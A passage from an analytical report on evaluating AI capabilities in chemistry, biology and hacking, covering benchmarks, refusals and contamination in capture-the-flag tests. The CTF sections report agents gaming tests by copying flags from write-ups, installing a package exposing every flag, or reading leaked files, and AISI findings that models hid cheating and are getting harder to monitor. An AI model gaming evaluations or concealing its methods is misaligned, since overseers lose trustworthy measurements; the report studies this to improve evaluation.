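OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also groups the two subjects, placing all three models in the GPT-5.6 family in the High category for biological and chemical risk. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists four tests under "Biological and Chemical", but their names refer to virology, laboratory protocols, tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, not chemistry. A combined rating may therefore rest mostly on evidence about biology.

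*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, reports the largest recent set of public results on chemistry. It tested 12 commercial models, without tools, on 1,835 multiple-choice questions on chemistry and 1,938 on biology. Chemistry scores ranged from 44.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 79.5% for GPT-5.5. The same two models scored 66.6% and 88.2% in biology. The chemistry questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that models know less chemistry.

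Most of the questions test background science, and some come from Chinese college entrance exams. Only 304 of the 3,773 concern a specific hazard, and 265 of those are about chemistry. On those 304, accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average, but the models' ranking changed little. General science scores therefore seem a reasonable guide to which models know more about chemical hazards, though they slightly overstate how much the models know.

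All these questions are closed-book, so they can't show whether a model with a gap in its chemical knowledge would fill it by reading a paper. A developer would need to know that before relying on data filtering.

### When the model refuses

A model that refuses a question usually gets no credit for it, whatever it knows or can look up. Wallace and colleagues found an extreme case on a free-response biology test, where the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. A version that no longer refused and had extra training in biology scored above the experts.

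Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 42% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if the tester ignores them. Either score may misstate what the model knows. If it had answered all 100 questions, it could have scored anywhere from 42%, with all 30 refused questions wrong, to 72%, with all 30 right. Ignoring refusals is especially risky if the model refuses the most hazardous questions, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones.

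Refusals can also distort a comparison between protocols. If a technical paper makes the model more likely to refuse, the model's open-book score could be lower than its closed-book score even though the paper helps whenever the model answers. A tester who saw only the totals might conclude that the model can't use documents.

Developers often avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which either has no safety training or has had the effects of that training removed. SecureBio calls such models "railfree". For the automated tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran several versions, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score for each test. Reporting the highest score is sensible for finding the limit of what a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. Anthropic also found, while testing Mythos 5.1, that the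 helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks.

Outside researchers usually can't get a helpful-only version of a commercial model. Jin and colleagues instead report knowledge and refusal separately. They estimate knowledge from the multiple-choice questions with a formula that allows for difficulty and guessing:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

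where θ is the model's knowledge and b is the question's difficulty. The 0.25 is the chance of guessing one of four options. When knowledge equals difficulty, the model has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The researchers choose the θ that best fits each model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

The profile includes a score from 0 to 100 for how well a model's defence holds up over several rounds of requests for harmful help. A third part of the profile covers 200 open-ended questions and records how often the model gives no usable answer and how severe the content is when it does answer.

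Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge (their θ values differed by 0.01), but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 on defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. A test that counted refusals as wrong answers could have made Claude Opus 4 look much less knowledgeable than DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the apparent defence may come from a filter outside the model. Three Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of the turns in these conversations. Jin and colleagues think a filter on the company's servers probably removed the replies. On the open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer 23% of the time. It returned an empty reply 19.5% of the time and refused in words only 3.5% of the time.

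Jin and colleagues multiply the share of questions a model answers by the average severity of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 63.9 if empty replies count as safe and 77.2 if they count as answers of its usual severity. The change moves it from below GPT-3.5-Turbo to above it. The first score describes what a customer receives, and the second estimates what the model might produce if someone removed the filter.

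These severity scores are better for ranking models than for judging absolute danger. A language model assigned them, and on a sample of 50 answers its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts. The knowledge score also does not fully separate knowledge from refusal. It counts an empty reply to a multiple-choice question as wrong, so a filter that blocked some of those questions would make the model look less knowledgeable. Jin and colleagues recommend that test designers report how often models return empty replies, which would help readers spot this problem.

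## What do tools add in biology?

Most of the tests described so far end when the model gives an answer. In an agent test, the model can check its work and try again before submitting it. Suppose the task is to write a program that controls a laboratory robot. The model can look up the robot's documentation, write a draft and run it in a simulator. If the simulator reports an error, the model can correct the program and run it again.

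Checking and retrying can raise a score even when the tools supply no new facts. If a model writes a working program 40% of the time, can recognise its failures and has four independent attempts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If it can't recognise failures, it has to pick a draft at random, and the probability stays at 40%. An agent's score therefore depends on the model's prior knowledge, the information it looked up and how many mistakes it caught.

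### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a standard laboratory method can join into a longer one. In the second, it writes a program for a liquid-handling robot to carry out the joining. The third is a novel bioinformatics problem relevant to misuse. Published methods exist for the first two tasks but not for the third.

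Each model attempted each task ten times. A program graded the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement met. For comparison, biologists spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each task. They had PhDs or similar industry experience and at least two years' experience programming in Python.

The table gives average scores, with the share of attempts that each model refused in brackets. The scores leave out refused attempts.

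| Who answered | DNA pieces | Robot program | Novel problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 (0%) | 0.51 (0%) | 0.39 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | 0.93 (0%) | No score (90%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | 1.00 (0%) | No score (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | 0.90 (0%) | No score (100%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 (0%) | 1.00 (0%) | 0.78 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | 0.73 (10%) | No score (100%) |
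| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) | 0.57 (0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1%) | 0.73 (0%) | 0.44 (1%) |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, the location of each ingredient and webcam photographs of the robot. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to load, the person passed back the error message, and the model consistently fixed the error on its next try. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced correctly joined DNA.

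Three successes are encouraging but leave a wide margin of error. Even if the true success rate were only 37%, three in a row would happen about one time in 20. The experiments also used the test piece that the manufacturer supplies to check that the kit works.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because agents in the simulated version had a simulator but didn't always use it to test their programs thoroughly. In the laboratory, the person kept running the program until the errors stopped. If so, having a tool was less important than using it every time.

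### Do agents apply known methods better than they invent new ones?

Liu and colleagues conclude that models know established methods well but are weaker at using their knowledge creatively on new problems. The scores fit this conclusion, since models averaged 0.84 on the DNA pieces and 0.80 on the robot program, while the four with usable scores averaged 0.55 on the novel problem.

Refusals could explain part of the gap, because the four models that refused the novel problem include some of the strongest on the other two tasks. But they can't explain all of it, because even if all four had answered and scored a perfect 1.00, the average for the eight models would have been 0.77, still slightly below the average on the robot task.

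Comparing each model's own scores across tasks weakens the case more. All four models with complete results did better on the DNA pieces than on the novel problem. But Qwen3.5 scored 0.57 on both the robot program and the novel problem, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.12 higher on the robot program, which is within the margin of error. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5 clearly did better on the robot program, so having a published method did not reliably make a task easier.

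The tasks also differ in much more than novelty. They have different requirements, so a score of 0.57 on one isn't equivalent to 0.57 on another. An answer to the novel problem must satisfy more conditions at once, which could make the problem harder even if a method for solving it were published.

Even the two documented tasks draw on different sources of knowledge. For the DNA pieces, the agents had no web search tool and their instructions named the joining method without explaining it, so they had to recall how it works. For the robot program, the researchers put the kit's manual in the agents' files, because the agents kept looking for it online and couldn't open it. The high scores on documented tasks therefore come partly from recall and partly from reasoning over provided materials. ABC-Bench doesn't include the DNA task with a manual or the robot task without one, so its results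 don't show how much each contributed.

The comparison with experts is also weaker than it appears. Every model with a usable score beat the median expert on every task, but that expert did very badly. On the DNA pieces, the published averages and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored at or near zero, while the other five scored about 0.75 or more. On the novel problem, the lowest seven of the 13 experts averaged less than 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.39 beat only those seven.

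Programming probably explains many of the experts' low scores. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated website or by hand, but this test required a Python script. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, its own account of the results, the nonprofit SecureBio says that experts fell behind most consistently on coding. It suggests that the novel problem may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, since the experts were most competitive there. The experts did have one advantage, because their instructions contained more hints about the biology than the agents' did.

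The most important result on the novel problem may be the highest score, 0.78, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved. It scored above all 13 experts, although it could neither recall nor look up a published method. It presumably combined well-known facts and techniques, but the score is hard to explain by recall alone. This suggests that removing a few documents about a hazardous method would not reliably stop an agent from working out something similar.

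Other evidence weakens the first half of the reading, that agents apply known methods well. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave agents data from published experiments and asked what the data showed. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the original study. Across 22 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate on the 111 tasks was 37.6%, and the best was 50.3%, excluding refusals.

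In many of the failures, agents did not follow standard practice. Some applied one fixed cut-off to measurements whose error bars differed more than a hundredfold, and so mistook noise for a real effect. Others included the start of a simulation in their averages, before its output had become reliable. In another task, the data were inconclusive and the right answer was to wait for one more experiment. Claude Opus 5 often named the missing experiment but decided without it, and was wrong in all eight graded attempts. The researchers chose tasks partly because agents had failed at similar ones, so the pass rates understate how agents would do on ordinary data. But the failures show that an agent can know a method and still not use it when it should.

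### Choosing and operating specialist software

Biologists use specialist software for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. Much of it is free to download but hard to use without training. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use protein-design software, notes that most earlier biosecurity tests of language models measured knowledge instead of tool use.

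In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could choose the right software and then run it. To test the choice of software, they wrote 61 questions and asked each with and without a list of 53 programs to choose from. Thirty-two questions described only what the software should do, and the other 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk. Seven models with web search answered every question three times.

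Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions with a list. Scores were only slightly lower without the list, so the models weren't relying on it. Many scores fell to between 30% and 70% on the questions with a biological goal. Refusals and content filters caused part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The added context may have confused them, or the second set may have been harder, since the two sets contained different questions.

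For the second part, the agents had to operate two programs that the researchers had already installed. Each model made ten attempts at each version of the task. One program makes predictions about viral proteins, and the agents had to reproduce numbers from the paper that introduced it. Lee and colleagues removed the tables of results from the agents' copies of the paper and the program's files, so the agents had to run the calculation instead of copying its result. An attempt succeeded only if the agent's number was within 0.01 of the correct one.

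Most models that attempted this task succeeded in some runs but not all. Failures often came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible approach, and a person watching might have caught it. Web search seems to have mattered little. The researchers examined the agents' records and concluded that the program's own files contained everything necessary and that anything found online was unnecessary at best.

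The other program designs proteins, and the agents had to use it to propose a new version of an existing protein. The researchers checked whether the agent had run the right functions and produced a valid file, but not whether the protein would work. One starting protein was fluorescent and harmless, and the program's files include a tutorial for it, while the other came from a virus and had no tutorial.

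This compares documented and undocumented work more closely than ABC-Bench does, because the software and the type of task stay the same. The agents had more trouble with the viral protein, as Liu and colleagues' interpretation would predict. But the data for that protein were also spread across two databases, and the most common error was to use only one of them, so the missing tutorial may have contributed little to the difficulty.

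Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions explained, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. For the fluorescent protein, the most detailed instructions helped, partly because they stated the correct length, which prevented a common error. For the viral protein, agents did worse as the instructions became more detailed. The researchers suspect that the extra details steered agents toward one database and away from the other. More material doesn't always help a model reason, and even an expert may struggle to predict which details an agent needs.

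Refusals or content filters stopped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from doing most of the tasks that involved viral proteins, so the results on those tasks come mainly from the other five models. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much the agents would help a novice.

### How agents and specialist software combine

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in July 2026. The brief describes two ways in which general agents and biological software could increase risk together. The first is that an agent could lower barriers by choosing a program, preparing its inputs, fixing errors and explaining the results. People could then use existing capabilities without the usual training, even if the science itself did not advance.

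Second, tools could raise the ceiling of harm. An agent could run several programs in sequence, use the results of one to adjust the next, and search through more designs than a person could. This might help even an expert do something that was previously impractical.

These two risks need different baselines. To measure a lower barrier, researchers would compare novices who have an agent with novices who have only the software. To measure a higher ceiling, they would compare experts who already know the software, with and without an agent. The RAND study bears mostly on the first risk, and the brief cites it as evidence that agents may reduce the expertise people need. Neither the RAND study nor the brief, which reports no new measurements, shows that agents raise the ceiling.

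The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should test agents and biological software together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. A language model might be poor at predicting how a protein behaves, and a prediction program might be useless to someone who can't prepare its inputs. Testing each separately could make both look safe. The Forum also recommends testing whether agents can reconstruct restricted software from published papers. If they can, the effect of removing a tool would depend partly on what the model knows and can read.

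### Comparing the same agent with and without tools

As with search, measuring what other tools add requires running the same model in the same agent program, with and without those tools. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Claude Opus 5 passed between 43% and 50% of tasks depending on which of three agent programs ran it. Both conditions would also need the same tasks, instructions, starting materials, time limit and treatment of refusals.

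The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Let S(tools, 4) be the score after four rounds of work with tools. The effect of the tools is then

S(tools, 4) − S(no tools, 4).

If the agent without tools gets only one try, the study instead measures S(tools, 4) − S(no tools, 1), which also includes any benefit from revising the answer. Researchers would also have to prevent the agent from looking up solutions.

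Neither ABC-Bench nor the RAND study compared results with and without tools, because their agents always had tools. Three other studies came closer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for questions about specific biology papers, first with no added material and then with a tool for searching a collection of papers. The tool raised scores sharply. These were the only tests in that group on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, the collection contained every paper the questions were about, so finding the right one was much easier than it would be on the open web.

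In the tests by Laurent and colleagues, web search and code also substantially raised scores and narrowed the differences between models on harmless tasks that involve long DNA sequences, where one wrong letter can spoil an answer. The researchers think running code was probably responsible, but the models gained both tools at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Models that could open files did about as well when the sequence was in a file as when it was in the question, but models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves. Code can make up for unreliable copying and arithmetic, but only once the model has the right data.

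*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing hazardous capability. It scored 15 models' proposals on 30 protein-design tasks against laboratory measurements withheld from the models. A score of 0 means a proposal is no better than the average variant in the measurements, and 1 means it is one standard deviation better. Each model first proposed candidates without tools, then revised them with specialist software for up to four rounds.

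The average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475. The first round with tools added 0.048 and the later rounds another 0.068. The share of proposals in the top tenth of all measured variants rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%. The models reached about three quarters of the final average score before they used any tools, though these scores can't show whether that came from recall or from reasoning about the protein.

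The researchers ran a control to try to separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra rounds. In the control, the models could revise their answers for the same number of rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to be reliable, so the gain of 0.116 is the combined effect of tools and revision. The researchers also set the models to use little reasoning where possible, and more reasoning might have changed the scores in either condition.

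How much of this would be uplift depends on the person. The agent might add little for a specialist who already uses the software, while someone who couldn't run it might gain both the 0.116 and the much larger part of the score that the models reached on their own.

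## Do hacking agents solve challenges or find the published answers?

Researchers mostly test AI agents' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises that a player solves by recovering a secret string called the flag. Contest organisers hide the flag behind a deliberate weakness in, for example, a website, a compiled program or an encrypted message. People compete in hundreds of these contests each year. To test an agent, researchers collect challenges from past contests, give the agent a computer with ordinary security tools and check whether it submits the correct flag.

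Grading is easy because a computer only has to compare the submitted flag with the correct one. But a correct flag earns the same point however the agent got it, so the score doesn't show which method the agent used. In a simple challenge, for example, the organisers might disguise a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. An agent can work out the shift and decode the message. It can also remember the flag from training, find it on a contestant's blog or open a file where the organisers left it by mistake.

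Old CTF challenges are especially prone to contamination and solution lookup, because players usually publish write-ups that explain their solutions and often include the flag.

### Old challenges and live contests

One way to avoid published answers is to enter agents in a contest while it is still running. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes software that does this. All the agents share one team account, but the software tracks their progress separately and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affect the human rankings.

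The researchers entered three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in five live contests in July and August 2025, running each model in two agent programs. They also ran them on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and about $3 of computing per attempt. On average, they solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and agent program solved old challenges at more than twice the rate of live ones.

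Contamination could explain the gap. The training data of all three models extend into 2024 or later, and many write-ups for the old challenges were public by then. But the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee, Bae and Yun compared difficulty using the contest weights from the website CTFtime, which are based on participation, placings and players' votes. The average weight was 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones. The researchers consider the two groups broadly comparable because the ranges overlap, but by this measure the live contests were somewhat harder. Each weight also covers a whole contest, so the weights don't measure the difficulty of particular challenges. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination.

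The live results also rest on few successes. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges, of which the best combination solved 17 and the three weakest solved nine each. Because the contests ended within days, the researchers could not repeat the runs often enough to estimate how much the scores would vary.

The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, so an old benchmark might still help compare models even if it inflates their scores. But with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the 6.3% is not a guide to what current agents can do in a live contest.

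### Looking up a solution

Lee, Bae and Yun also gave one of the agent programs, D-CIPHER, a web search tool and ran it on the old challenges. Its successes rose from 68 to 130 out of 540 combinations of model and challenge, or from 12.59% to 24.07%.

The logs contained 71 lookups. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found a write-up and used it. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which gives access to every flag in the collection.

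If each of the 71 lookups led to a separate success, only 59 successes would remain that didn't involve a lookup, fewer than the 68 without search. Lookup could therefore account for the entire gain. But an agent had several attempts at each challenge, so some lookups may have been for the same challenge, and the agent might have solved some of these challenges anyway.

In one run, the agent used search to read general guides to a common type of weakness, not to look up the answer. It then analysed the program and recovered the flag itself. However, D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without search, so the guides may have made no difference.

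The instructions probably made lookups more common. They were to begin with a web search, and for some types of challenge they included a sample plan that began with research into "techniques and solutions". Lee, Bae and Yun point out that human players also begin by searching. But a player in a live contest finds only general advice, because nobody has published a solution yet, while a search about an old challenge can turn up the answer itself. The 71 lookups show that the answers are easy to find, but they don't measure how often an agent would look for them without being told to search.

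CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found lookups in its own tests, though they were much rarer. For a review published in late 2025, it used a language model to pick out suspicious runs from the records of earlier tests, and people then checked them. One benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, which AI companies also use to test their models. GPT-5 solved challenges by finding a flag or walkthrough online in three cases, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so in one. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it reviewed, most of which were older or less capable.

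Agents also found a flag that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file, which cutting off internet access would not have prevented. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" whenever an agent gets information during a test that it wasn't meant to have, whether from the web or from a stray file. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

Every model in CAISI's review tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but guessing never worked. CAISI also found a different kind of shortcut in a test of exploiting known software flaws. Several models produced the required effect on the target computer without using the intended flaw, and the automatic grader counted these attempts as successes.

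CAISI's counts may be too low, because its review could have missed cases and the records came from tests run for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, and that searching online for solutions was a common method. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Attempts can therefore be common even if few affect a score.

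### Telling an agent not to use what it remembers

An agent without web search can still remember a solution. To test for this, Lee, Bae and Yun ran a separate experiment in which they told the original version of D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on reasoning. GPT-4.1 then solved 17 of the 180 old challenges, down from 26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 18, down from 23. Their combined successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%.

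The researchers conclude that a significant part of the agents' success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. But the instruction may have made the agents perform worse. Solving a CTF requires general knowledge of programming, encryption and security tools that a model learns in training. The researchers wanted to allow this knowledge, but a model that took the instruction literally would avoid using it. A model may also be unable to obey, since it can't reliably tell whether an idea came from a write-up or from general experience with similar problems.

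Chance could also explain the gap. If the two sets of runs were independent, a gap of 14 or more successes would occur about one time in ten without any real effect. Both sets used the same challenges, so comparing the results challenge by challenge would be more precise.

A later review, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), conflates the two experiments. Its entry for CTFusion reads "71 memorization events detected; 29% success drop after removal". The 71 events were online lookups, not memorisation, and the 29% drop came from adding an instruction to an agent that didn't have the search tool. Nobody removed the 71 lookups and measured the score again. The distinction between lookups and memorisation matters because disconnecting the agent from the internet prevents online lookups but not recall.

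### Asking for the flag without the files

A more direct test of recall is to describe a challenge to a model without giving it the files needed to solve it. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reveree*, a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. They used 27 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and 61 from NYU CTF Bench.

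Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). GPT-5 and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, produced none. No model produced an exact flag from the NYU collection. The researchers also counted partial matches, in which the answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges, but no model exceeded 3.3% on the NYU ones.

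The exact matches are strong evidence of recall, since a model is very unlikely to guess a whole flag. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often contain words related to the challenge and a model could guess four characters from the description.

With the files and tools, Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of the picoCTF challenges and 48.3% of the NYU ones. Reciting flags could therefore explain only a small part of its success, unless the test missed many flags that the model knew. It may have missed some, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models recall more facts when they can reason first, and Wang and colleagues found that contamination can be almost undetectable. A model may also remember how to get a flag even if it has forgotten the flag itself.

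How agents worked on the harder challenges also suggests that they mostly analysed the programs. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded which ones each run reached. On the NYU challenges, agents recognised the program's central procedure in 76% of successful runs but only 46% of failed ones. If they had mostly been recalling flags, that gap would have been much smaller.

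On picoCTF the pattern was reversed, and successful runs reached fewer analysis stages than failed ones. This could be a sign of recall, but many picoCTF challenges are easy enough to solve without a full analysis, so skipping stages doesn't prove that an agent already knew the answer.

### Altering the challenge

Benkraouda and colleagues also reran the challenges that three models had solved, giving each a new name or a paraphrased description but leaving the program unchanged. On picoCTF, neither change reduced success by more than five percentage points. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 points with either change. Codex lost 18.8 points with a new name and 12.5 with a paraphrased description, and GPT-5 lost 30 and 25, respectively.

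Benkraouda and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that agents rely partly on surface cues, although the agents still solved most of the altered challenges. However, each model had only one attempt at each original challenge, and the researchers altered and reran only the ones it had solved. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would fail about 20% of those reruns even if the challenges were unchanged. The researchers did not rerun the unaltered challenges, so we can't tell how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

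The losses were also smaller on picoCTF, where models could recall more of the flags, than on the NYU challenges. If altered wording mainly disrupted memory, they should have been larger. A simpler explanation is that agents solve the easy picoCTF challenges reliably and the NYU ones only some of the time. The small losses on picoCTF don't rule out reliance on memory either, because a model could still recognise a challenge from the program.

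In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered the code instead. They used 16 Python challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, another public collection. A tool rewrote the code without changing its behaviour and confirmed that the original solution still worked. The researchers tested nine models, four of them at two levels of reasoning, and ran each configuration five times on each version of a challenge.

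| Version of the code | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of redundant code and comments added | 64.0% |
| New names and added code together | 55.7% |
| Heavily disguised by a separate program | 28.4% |

The original score is high partly because the researchers chose challenges that strong models could already solve. Each version, including the original, had 1,040 attempts, so chance explains much less here than in the Reveree comparison.

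Changing the names in the code made almost no difference to success, so the models weren't relying on familiar names. The larger changes did reduce success, but cluttered or disguised code is also harder to analyse, so the drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the original solutions. In 97.9% of failures, the agent used up its text allowance before submitting a correct flag. Agents also used tools almost twice as often on the version with several kinds of added code as on the original.

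The disguised version provides some evidence that agents weren't simply reciting flags. The flags stayed the same, so a model that had memorised one could have submitted it without reading the code. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a program, which works however the code is written. If agents always solved those three, their overall success rate of 28.4% means they succeeded only about 12% of the time on the other 13. Recited flags therefore probably account for few of the successes on the original versions, although heavy disguise might also stop a model from recognising a challenge it knows.

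### Tracing where each flag came from

Another approach is to examine how an agent obtained each flag, using execution records of the commands it ran, the results it received and any reasoning it wrote down. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, used these records to build an auditing method called CTF-ABACUS. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, all using D-CIPHER.

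For each attempt, the method finds where the flag first appears and the step at which the agent first exploited the target. If the flag came from the target after that step, the record supports counting the attempt as a demonstrated exploit. If it first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or got it some other way.

Language models from two companies judged where exploitation began. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.8, was also being tested. Security researchers then judged 92 sampled cases without seeing the method's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7% of those that a flag had appeared without one.

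The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,388 usable attempts, or about 76%. Demonstrated exploits accounted for 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the totals. The figures for demonstrated exploits and online lookups were calculated from the study's published percentages and counts, because the study does not report them.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
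|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in written reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed without an exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up online | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed, leaked during the run or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

An agent can work out a flag without demonstrating an exploit, so a missing exploit does not prove that the flag was memorised. The reviewers judged that, of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, the agent had worked out 115 and recalled nine. In the letter-shifting challenge, for instance, a model might solve the problem by decoding the message in its written reasoning without running any code, and the record would then contain no attack on a target.

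Exposed flags also inflate scores, but they don't involve memory. An agent may run a basic command to inspect a file and find the flag in plain view, without showing the skill the challenge was meant to test. On very easy challenges, inspecting the file may be close to the intended solution, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers can't always tell an exposed flag from an intended solution.

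Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recalled and looked-up flags combined. Fixing the challenge files would therefore make these scores more accurate than removing published solutions would. On Cybench, 31.0% of recovered flags had neither a demonstrated exploit nor a verified derivation, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny, a smaller benchmark.

The study describes one case of recall and one of lookup in detail, and in both the agent couldn't reach the material it needed. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program for an InterCode challenge, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag without seeing the program. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target in a Cybench challenge, so it took the flag from the organisers' public write-up. Both attempts would normally have counted as successes, even though a broken challenge should be impossible to solve.

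Simple automatic checks can't replace a full reading of the record. Milner and colleagues tried to detect unsupported flags by searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. The check picked out 29.0% of unsupported flags but also 28.2% of those with a demonstrated exploit, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be part of a real analysis or simply reveal an exposed flag, depending on what the agent did before.

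How a flag is obtained depends on the model as well as the challenge. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the challenges. In 40.3% of these, some recoveries had a demonstrated exploit and others did not. A tester therefore can't label a challenge sound once and assume the label holds for every model.

### What a record can't show about memory

The nine recalled flags are a lower bound on how often memory helped, because an execution record shows what an agent did but not where it got the idea. If a model remembers a write-up's method but not its flag, it may follow the remembered steps, exploit the target and recover the flag. CTF-ABACUS would count this as a demonstrated exploit, even though another model might have had to discover the method by analysing the program.

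A model that solves a challenge with a remembered method has still shown that it can carry out an attack, which could help an attacker whenever a real system has a well-documented weakness. But the success would be poor evidence that the model could find an unknown flaw. It would also be hard to predict how the model would do without the remembered method. None of these studies measures how often models use remembered methods.

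A model's written reasoning can help distinguish recall from derivation, but it is not always reliable. A model might recall a flag and then write a plausible derivation for it. In AISI's cyber tests, models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and they didn't consistently admit it when asked afterwards. Reasoning that doesn't mention a known solution is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

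AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from AISI's tests. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without visible working, while the previous limit was about 6 minutes.

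## What do previously unknown software flaws show?

Unlike an old CTF challenge, a software flaw that nobody has reported has no published solution. Security researchers call it a zero-day, because the software's maintainers have had zero days to fix it.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model can't have learned about a zero-day in training, so its discovery of one "must be genuine". By contrast, when they asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

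The argument assumes that the flaw really is unknown. Programmers often copy code between projects, so someone may have fixed a mistake in one project while it remained in another. A model trained on the fix could then recognise the same flaw in the other project. A model has probably also seen the code of popular open-source software in training, even if no document mentioned the flaw. Tighidet and colleagues found that models reason better about documents on familiar subjects, and they might also reason better about familiar code.

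### Recalling an answer or recalling a technique

Suppose a bicycle mechanic finds a crack in a frame that nobody has inspected. The mechanic can't have read about this crack, but may already have learned that frames tend to crack near the joints.

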